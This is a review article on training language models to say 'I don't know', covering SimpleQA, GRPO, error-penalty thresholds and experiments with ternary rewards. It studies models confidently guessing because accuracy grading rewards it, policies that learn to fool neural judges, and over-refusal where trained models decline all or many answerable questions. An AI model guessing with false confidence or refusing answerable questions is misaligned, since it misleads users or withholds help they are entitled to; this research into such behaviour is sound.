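# Rewarding Language Models for Abstaining and Penalizing Confident Errors

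## Background: three outcomes and how training scores them

A language model can respond to a factual question by giving the right answer, giving a wrong one, or saying "I don't know." For example, if asked which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, it could say "Wout Weghorst" (right), "Virgil van Dijk" (wrong), or "I don't know." Most tests of language models give a point for the right answer and nothing for the other two responses. Some researchers have trained models with a different score, in which a wrong answer loses points and "I don't know" falls between right and wrong. It is still unclear whether models trained this way learn to tell which questions they can answer correctly, or only learn to refuse.

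The World Cup question comes from SimpleQA, a test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Its grading rules separate the three outcomes. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, because it contradicts the correct answer even though it hedges. Any response that declines to answer counts as an abstention, which SimpleQA labels "not attempted", whether it says "I don't know" or advises looking the answer up online.

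### Hallucination, coverage and calibration

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Hallucination is easy to measure when every question has one short answer. The hallucination rate is then the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, and coverage is the share that it answers, correctly or not.

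Two models from 2024 show how these numbers can lead to different rankings. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions in SimpleQA, getting 38.2% of the whole set right and 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 65%, with 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o scores higher if errors carry no penalty, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, Claude scores higher, with about −7 points per hundred questions against −23. Both then score below a model that declines every question, which gets zero. Declining everything is the easiest way to avoid errors, and a low hallucination rate alone cannot rule it out.

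Four question sets recur in this research:

- SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions on many topics, which its makers chose because GPT-4 models tended to get them wrong.
- Natural Questions, from 2019, consists of real queries to Google's search engine, with answers from Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA, from 2017, consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts; Wei and colleagues already considered it and Natural Questions too easy for the models of 2024.
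- CRAG, from 2024, tests models that can look things up, and supplies simulated web and database searches to go with its questions.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some signal of how likely it is to be right. The model is calibrated if this signal matches how often it is right, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

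Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. The first is calibrated: it attaches 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. The second attaches 90% to all 100 answers, so it is overconfident. The models have the same accuracy, but their results differ if they must decline whenever confidence is below 75%. Under that rule, the first model makes 5 errors and gives up 15 answers that would have been right, while the second declines nothing and makes 40 errors.

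Calibration alone is still not enough. A third model that gave every answer 60% confidence and got 60 of 100 right would be perfectly calibrated, but under the same rule it would decline all 100 questions. Its confidence is the same for the questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot, so it gives no information about the division between them, called the model's knowledge boundary.

Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two rates roughly matched for o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. So how often a model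 repeats an answer can help show how reliable it is, even when the model's stated confidence is inaccurate.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples its response from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. When a program can check responses against a known answer, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

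The method became prominent through DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that a first version, trained almost purely on whether its final answers were correct, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 round of a US school mathematics competition. For reasoning tasks, they avoided using a second neural network as judge because the model in training tends to find responses that fool it. Such a judge is harder to avoid for factual questions, because the same name or date can be written in several ways. SimpleQA uses a language model as its grader, and when Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with two.

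The usual reward is binary. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 1 if a response's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. A ternary reward separates the two. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty. The size of λ determines how likely an answer must be to be correct for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

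*KARL* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, describes the goal as a model that abstains only when it would probably be wrong. The reward doesn't label which questions to decline, so the model can learn this only from the scores of its own attempts.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO removes the need for this network by comparing the model's responses with one another.

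For each question, the algorithm first draws a group of G responses from the current model. A grader gives each response a reward, r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that eight responses to the World Cup question include two that are right, two abstentions and four that are wrong. The advantages depend on which reward the grader applies:

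| Response | Number | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward, λ = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

GRPO then updates the model, raising the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, including any reasoning before the answer, gets the same advantage. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one update.

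With the binary reward, training penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as "Virgil van Dijk". With the ternary reward, training encourages the abstention, because its reward of zero is above the group's average of −0.25. If the model had instead given six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average would be 0.625 and training would discourage the same "I don't know". With λ = 1, training encourages abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. A single fixed reward could therefore, in principle, teach a model to decline some questions and answer others.

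If all eight responses earn the same reward, whether they are all correct or all abstentions, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also cannot reinforce a response that never appears in the group, so a model that never abstains cannot start to learn when it should. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly a given penalty acts from one question to the next. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also considers a variant of GRPO that omits this division.

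The last part of the procedure holds the model near its starting point, usually called the reference model. GRPO subtracts a penalty from its objective, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the model in training favours responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises movement away from the reference distribution (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

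Suppose the reference model answers a question with "I don't know" 5% of the time. If training raises that to 50% and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 0.83; at 100%, it is about 3.0. The penalty discourages the model from refusing more often, but how strongly depends on β. Guo and colleagues used a β of 0.001, with groups of 16 responses. With that β, always refusing this question would incur a penalty of 0.003, compared with advantages of around one. They also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the divergence was no longer measured from the original model.

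Researchers disagree on whether the penalty is useful. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, drops it so that the model can explore more widely. But *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without the penalty got worse over training when rewards were sparse. That experiment trained models from scratch and measured divergence from the model that produced the latest batch of responses, so it is weak evidence about language models that start from a well-trained reference.

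### Earlier penalties for wrong answers

Examiners were penalizing wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, a practice called negative marking, long before language models existed. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so if a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of 1/(k−1) for each wrong answer makes the average gain from blind guessing zero. On a five-option question, the penalty is a quarter of a point, so a one-in-five chance of gaining a point offsets a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter. A student who can rule out one option still gains a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing, so partial knowledge still earns some reward. Open questions such as those in SimpleQA have no fixed number of options, so this formula cannot set their penalty.

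In 1970 C. K. Chow published the best rule for deciding when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should reject an input and leave it to another procedure. The classifier should reject whenever the probability of the most likely category falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where the penalty is 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error. The classifier should then answer only when that probability is above 0.8. A test that gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank would have the same threshold if it deducted four points per error. The 2020 paper also points out that the classifier only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. This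 is a weaker requirement than full calibration.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are already known. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, instead tried to train a system to decide when to abstain. Their system was an agent, rather than a language model, that answered questions by following links through a database of facts, for instance from France to its president and then to the city where he lives. Earlier agents of this type always gave an answer, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the right entry and 0 otherwise. Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" option. When the reward for it was the same as for a correct answer, the agent learned to choose it every time. They settled on rewards of 10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one.

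On the public dataset FB15k-237, the share of the agent's answers that were correct rose from 24.75% to 40.11%, while it answered 58% of the questions. The share of all questions it got right fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the questions it declined were ones it would have answered wrongly. Blanket refusal could not have produced these results.

In the same experiments, when Godin and colleagues cut the reward for a correct answer to 0.625 and left the penalty at 0.1, the agent answered almost nothing. It would have earned more by answering every question, even if it was right only a quarter of the time, as their ordinary agent was. That would have earned about 0.08 per question, compared with zero for abstaining. The agent may have learned to avoid the penalty before it learned to find answers.

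In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) extended the ternary reward to language models. They trained two small models using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value that they varied between the two for "I don't know".

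## Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in two parts why language models guess. First, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if every training text is true. Second, later stages of training should remove these errors, but developers compare models mostly by accuracy, and guessing raises accuracy.

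### Errors from pretraining

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text, so it can also serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts a statement if its probability is above a cutoff and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues consider how this judge would do on a mixture of half true statements and half errors picked at random. They prove a lower bound on how often the model itself generates errors:

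$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's rate of false statements, and err_iiv is the judge's rate of mistakes ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing how often the model and the training text produce statements above the cutoff. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If there are also far more possible false statements than valid ones, the model errs at least about twice as often as the judge.

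No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so the judge can only guess when a birthday is missing from the training text. To estimate how many facts are missing, the proof uses Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample appear exactly once, further sampling would turn up many new ones. The proof shows that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get national capitals wrong, because they appear many times. Because training cannot depend on answers it never included, Kalai and colleagues can treat the missing birthdays as if someone drew them at random after training.

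A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because its responses look nothing like the training text, which makes δ large. Later training could teach a model to respond this way to selected questions. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that such training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The persistence of hallucinations therefore needs a separate explanation.

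### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with a short result, Observation 1. Suppose a test-taker knows that the grading is binary but is unsure which response is correct. Observation 1 is that, whatever the test-taker believes, abstaining never has the highest expected score.

An abstention always scores 0, and the expected score of any other response is the probability that it is correct. At least one of the finitely many possible responses is correct, so these probabilities add up to at least 1. At least one response therefore has a probability above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

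A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003 points, while abstaining scores 0. Grading by accuracy sets the error penalty λ to 0, which gives a correctness threshold of t = 0. The proof assumes that each question has a correct answer. If a question has none, guessing and abstaining both score 0.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards they considered influential in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. On SWE-bench, a faulty fix gets the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

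The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The review covers a small sample of ten benchmarks and considers only their headline scores. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports calibration error, and the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards includes tests on which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. Still, the review supports the narrower claim that a developer who wanted to rank higher on these leaderboards had little reason to teach a model to abstain.

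Two OpenAI models from 2025 show what accuracy leaves out. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction to make a best guess. The last two columns give the score per hundred questions without an error penalty and with a penalty of 1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
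| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 21.8 | −54.9 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini by 4.6 percentage points but makes almost four times as many errors. The last row suggests that its lead in accuracy comes from guessing rather than greater knowledge, since the lead disappears when GPT-5-mini guesses too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives somewhat different figures that show the same pattern. There, o4-mini gets 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong.

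### What binary rewards do to refusals

Observation 1 identifies the best strategy on a test but does not show that training leads a model to adopt it. With a binary reward, GRPO discourages "I don't know" only if another response in the same group is correct, since otherwise every response in the group gets the same reward.

A formula from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, shows how uneven this pressure is. They use the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question with probability h, and its answers are right with probability p. With a binary reward and a group of n responses, the average push towards answering is roughly

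$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,p$$

With groups of eight and a model that answers 90% of the time, the direct push against abstaining is about 0.50 on a question the model gets right in 80% of its attempts, and about 0.03 on one it gets right in 5%. This push therefore falls mostly on questions the model should answer anyway. If training on one question had no effect on others, the model could keep declining questions it cannot answer. But training on one question does affect others, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

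In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this by training four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization rather than GRPO. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. In the standard version, every problem was meant to be solvable and the reward was binary, so declining never earned a reward.

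They then gave the models questions that nobody could answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and 246 competition problems they had altered. In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original gives the first integer, but the altered version leaves it out. After standard training, a model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

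All four models refused less often after training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across all the models and question sets, refusal rates after training ranged from 0% to 16%. The models had not trained on unanswerable problems, so they must have learned the habit of answering from the solvable ones.

Shi and colleagues also reversed the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

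The small loss of accuracy shows that the model was not refusing every mathematics question. The result for factual questions is harder to interpret because that test contained only questions the model should decline, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The experiment also rewarded models for noticing that a question has no answer. Finding a model's knowledge boundary requires a different skill, which is recognizing that a question has an answer the model does not know.

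Later comparisons support this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu, an open model, across the stages of its post-training (everything after pretraining) and found that the stage using verifiable rewards made the model abstain less often when it should. The paper also reports that training models to reason improved accuracy but worsened abstention. Greater accuracy did, however, accompany better abstention on mathematics problems with missing information, though it accompanied worse abstention on questions about events after the model's training data ended. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and also attributed the poorer abstention to the reasoning training.

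### How much incentives explain

These experiments show that a binary reward can remove abstention, but Kalai and colleagues make the broader claim that benchmarks are the main obstacle. Benchmarks do not set the rewards used in training, but according to Kalai and colleagues, developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. This indirect effect is plausible, but they do not measure its strength, and OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

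Accuracy scores may make a more cautious model less attractive to build, but they do not prevent a developer from building one. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and presented the newer model's lower error rate as progress.

Developers also had reasons to discourage errors before this paper appeared. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The 2025 preprint cites several methods of training on human or AI feedback that reduced hallucinations. Vempala's summary that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors is therefore too strong to describe all post-training. He bases this on current evaluations being binary, but evaluations are only one influence on what developers reward.

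#### Users who prefer confident answers

Human preferences may also lead models to guess. Many developers train models on people's ratings of responses, and if the raters prefer decisive answers, this training will favour confidence whatever the benchmarks measure. Wei Xing, an academic critic of the OpenAI paper, argues in Live Science that users want confident answers to any question. He adds that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes extra computation, so companies have commercial reasons to let models guess.

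The experiment by Shi and colleagues helps separate these causes. They computed the reward by rule from the final answer, with no human ratings, and the models still lost most of their refusals. Human preference is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it may well add to it in commercial models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites evidence that post-training makes models more overconfident than their pretrained versions, an increase that either cause could explain.

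Kalai and colleagues accept part of Xing's point, acknowledging that users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be and that the harm from an error depends on the situation. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. This answers the complaint that models would have to refuse constantly, but it would not make refusals more popular with customers.

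#### Whether a model can know what it doesn't know

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They write that a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it always has to produce another token. They also argue that it has no internal record of which facts it has learned, and that a low probability means only that similar text was rare in training. In their view, rewards can change the style of the output but not these limitations. As evidence, they report that hallucinations disappeared when an external program checked each claim against a structured store of facts and forced the model to abstain if the check failed.

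The first part of this argument is weak. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern. The success of an external checker also does not show that training cannot help. Wei and colleagues found that the answers a model repeats most often are more likely to be right, so a probability that reflects only patterns in text can still be a useful guide to accuracy.

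OpenAI had already responded to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain. It adds that recognizing one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence. The more moderate critics concentrate on this second, harder case.

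Yona and colleagues argue that models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

The researchers simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to give up 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC was 0.95 or above. The researchers suggest that companies often release models that guess because they are unwilling to accept such losses.

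This explanation is compatible with the one from incentives. How well a model can identify its doubtful answers determines how many right answers it must give up to avoid each error. Accuracy grading lowers the score for each right answer lost but gives no credit for the errors avoided. The two explanations lead to different predictions about penalizing errors. A penalty should mainly remove wrong answers if the model can already identify the doubtful ones, but it will remove right and wrong answers together if the model cannot.

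The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini fit the first prediction. On the plain questions, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. The model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, including two fine-tuned to abstain with a method called Trust-Align. For the smaller one, fine-tuning raised the share of unanswerable questions declined from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered 49.1% of all answerable questions and 43.2% of those the fine-tuned version declined. The fine-tuned model was therefore only slightly more likely to decline answerable questions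 that the original got wrong than ones it got right. A large rise in correct abstentions is not enough to show that a model has learned where its knowledge ends. Trust-Align does not use a ternary reward, however, so an error penalty might produce better choices.

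## Choosing the penalty: how its size sets the threshold

Suppose a grader gives a reward of c for a correct answer, a for an abstention and w for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of pc + (1−p)w, while abstaining earns a for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when

$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. It measures how far the reward for abstaining lies along the range from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one. If the reward for abstaining is halfway between the other two, t is 1/2, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

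### Penalizing errors or paying for abstentions

Three versions of this score are common:

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1+λ) |
| 1 | a | −1 | (1+a)/2 |
| 1 | a | 0 | a |

The first version penalizes errors, and the last gives credit for abstentions without penalizing errors. The two can set the same threshold, because adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. For example, a score might give 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each reward gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and multiplying by four then gives 1, 0 and −3. An abstention credit of 0.75 therefore creates the same incentive as an error penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues show that this equivalence holds for any threshold.

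*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the intermediate form, with rewards of 1−t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error. Its advantage is that every reward stays between −1 and 1, whereas λ grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, reaching 99 at a threshold of 0.99. Equivalent versions of the score may still affect a model differently when they appear in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to an error penalty.

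Suppose a model is 60% sure that Wout Weghorst is the answer to the World Cup question. Its expected reward for saying so is 0.6 − 0.4λ:

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The threshold rises quickly at first and then slowly as λ grows. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases it by 0.5, but raising λ from 9 to 10 increases it by less than 0.01.

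If a model followed this rule exactly, its accuracy on the questions it answered would be at least t, because each answer would have a probability above t of being right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as idealized behaviour rather than a guarantee, since a trained model may misjudge its chances or fail to learn the best policy. The rule also does not determine coverage, which depends on how often the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

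### Setting the penalty from real costs

Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator, so no single penalty suits every use. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express such differences in dollars. Their price of error, E, is the amount an organization would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and their price of abstention, A, is the amount it would pay to avoid one non-answer. If a correct answer costs nothing, the three rewards are 0, −A and −E, and the general rule gives

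$$t = 1-\frac{A}{E}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{E}{A}-1$$

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis, an example of E, from malpractice lawsuits. They assume one error per 100 diagnoses and one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, with each lawsuit costing $500,000 and two-thirds of lawsuits involving a genuine error. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs $333 on average. If an abstention passes the case to a doctor whose time costs $33 (an illustrative figure, not theirs), the threshold is about 0.9 and λ is about 9.

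The estimate of $333 is rough and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. Zellinger and Thomson also give a figure of about $1,000 for the same cost, which would raise λ from 9 to about 29 but the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.97. The threshold depends just as much on the cost of an abstention. If no doctor is available and abstaining does as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

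### How grading mistakes move the threshold

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts a share α of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share β of right ones (false negatives), but always recognizes an abstention. The probability that it accepts an answer is then

$$p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha = \alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

Answering pays when this probability is above t. As long as α + β is below 1, the threshold for the true probability p becomes

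$$t' = \frac{t-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Mistakes in 5% of cases have the following effects:

| Intended threshold | Grader rejects 5% of right answers | Grader accepts 5% of wrong answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

At high thresholds, rejecting right answers shifts the threshold much more than accepting wrong ones does. With λ = 9, a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones moves the threshold to 1, so even a model that is certain gains nothing by answering. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only if α = λβ, so at λ = 9 the grader would have to accept wrong answers at nine times the rate it rejects right ones.

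A binary reward is less sensitive to such mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the mistakes multiply the training signal by 1 − α − β, which weakens the signal but does not reverse it as long as α + β is below 1. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best score on programming tests only from 0.892 to 0.869. Those models could not abstain, so the result does not show that training with an error penalty would be robust to the same mistakes.

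Some graders are accurate enough that this matters little. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, graded mathematics answers by exact matching, which can reject a right answer written in different notation. Such cases made up 10% to 21% of the apparent errors, depending on the model, but only about 1% of all responses. These figures imply that the grader rejected at most about 1.3% of right answers for this reason, which would raise a threshold from 0.91 to 0.92.

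Language models used as judges can be much less reliable. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, used a judge that agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. They trained with λ = 1, where accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones would cancel out if the two mistakes occurred at equal rates. With λ = 9, the same judge could make abstaining earn more reward on average than any answer, if enough of its mistakes were rejections of right answers.

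### Training models at different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues call training with an error penalty "Reinforced Hesitation". They trained a separate copy of a model at each value of λ and kept the other settings the same, using the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For medicine they used the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of answered questions that the model got right:

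| λ | t | MATH: coverage | Wrong | Accuracy | MedMCQA: coverage | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 93.9% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 91.8% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 65.6% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% | – | – |

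Larger penalties reduced coverage and errors in both subjects, and accuracy stayed above the threshold wherever the table includes it. The accuracy result is weak evidence on MATH, because even the model trained without a penalty was right more than 83% of the time. It is stronger on MedMCQA, where the model trained without a penalty was right only half the time. The medical model trained at λ = 10 declined almost every question, which is reasonable given that its threshold was 91% and no other medical model exceeded 87% accuracy.

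The loss of correct answers also fits the formula. On MATH, raising λ from 5 to 10 reduced errors by 2.5 percentage points and correct answers by 19, a loss of between seven and eight correct answers for each error avoided. That trade is worth making if the penalty for an error is ten points, but not if it is five.

Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models had declined the right questions by testing how well the λ = 0 model, which almost never abstains, did on them. It got 88.5% of all the MATH problems right, but only 33.6% of those that the λ = 1 model declined, and 41.4%, 54.8% and 75.2% of those declined by the models trained at λ = 2, 5 and 10. Its accuracy on each declined set is below the corresponding threshold, so on average these models were right to decline. The comparison is indirect because the λ = 0 model was trained differently and may not be able to answer the same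 questions.

The exact penalty mattered less than its rough size. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored every MATH model at every penalty, the model trained at the matching penalty scored highest in three of five cases, and a model trained at a nearby penalty did in the other two. Scores differed widely only between models trained at very different penalties. With a ten-point penalty for errors, the λ = 10 model scored 0.39 per problem and the λ = 0 model scored −0.20. They therefore recommend choosing λ by trying several values on a set of development questions.

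Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, a, instead of the error penalty. Their two models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, gave these results on MedMCQA:

| a | t | Granite: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
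| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

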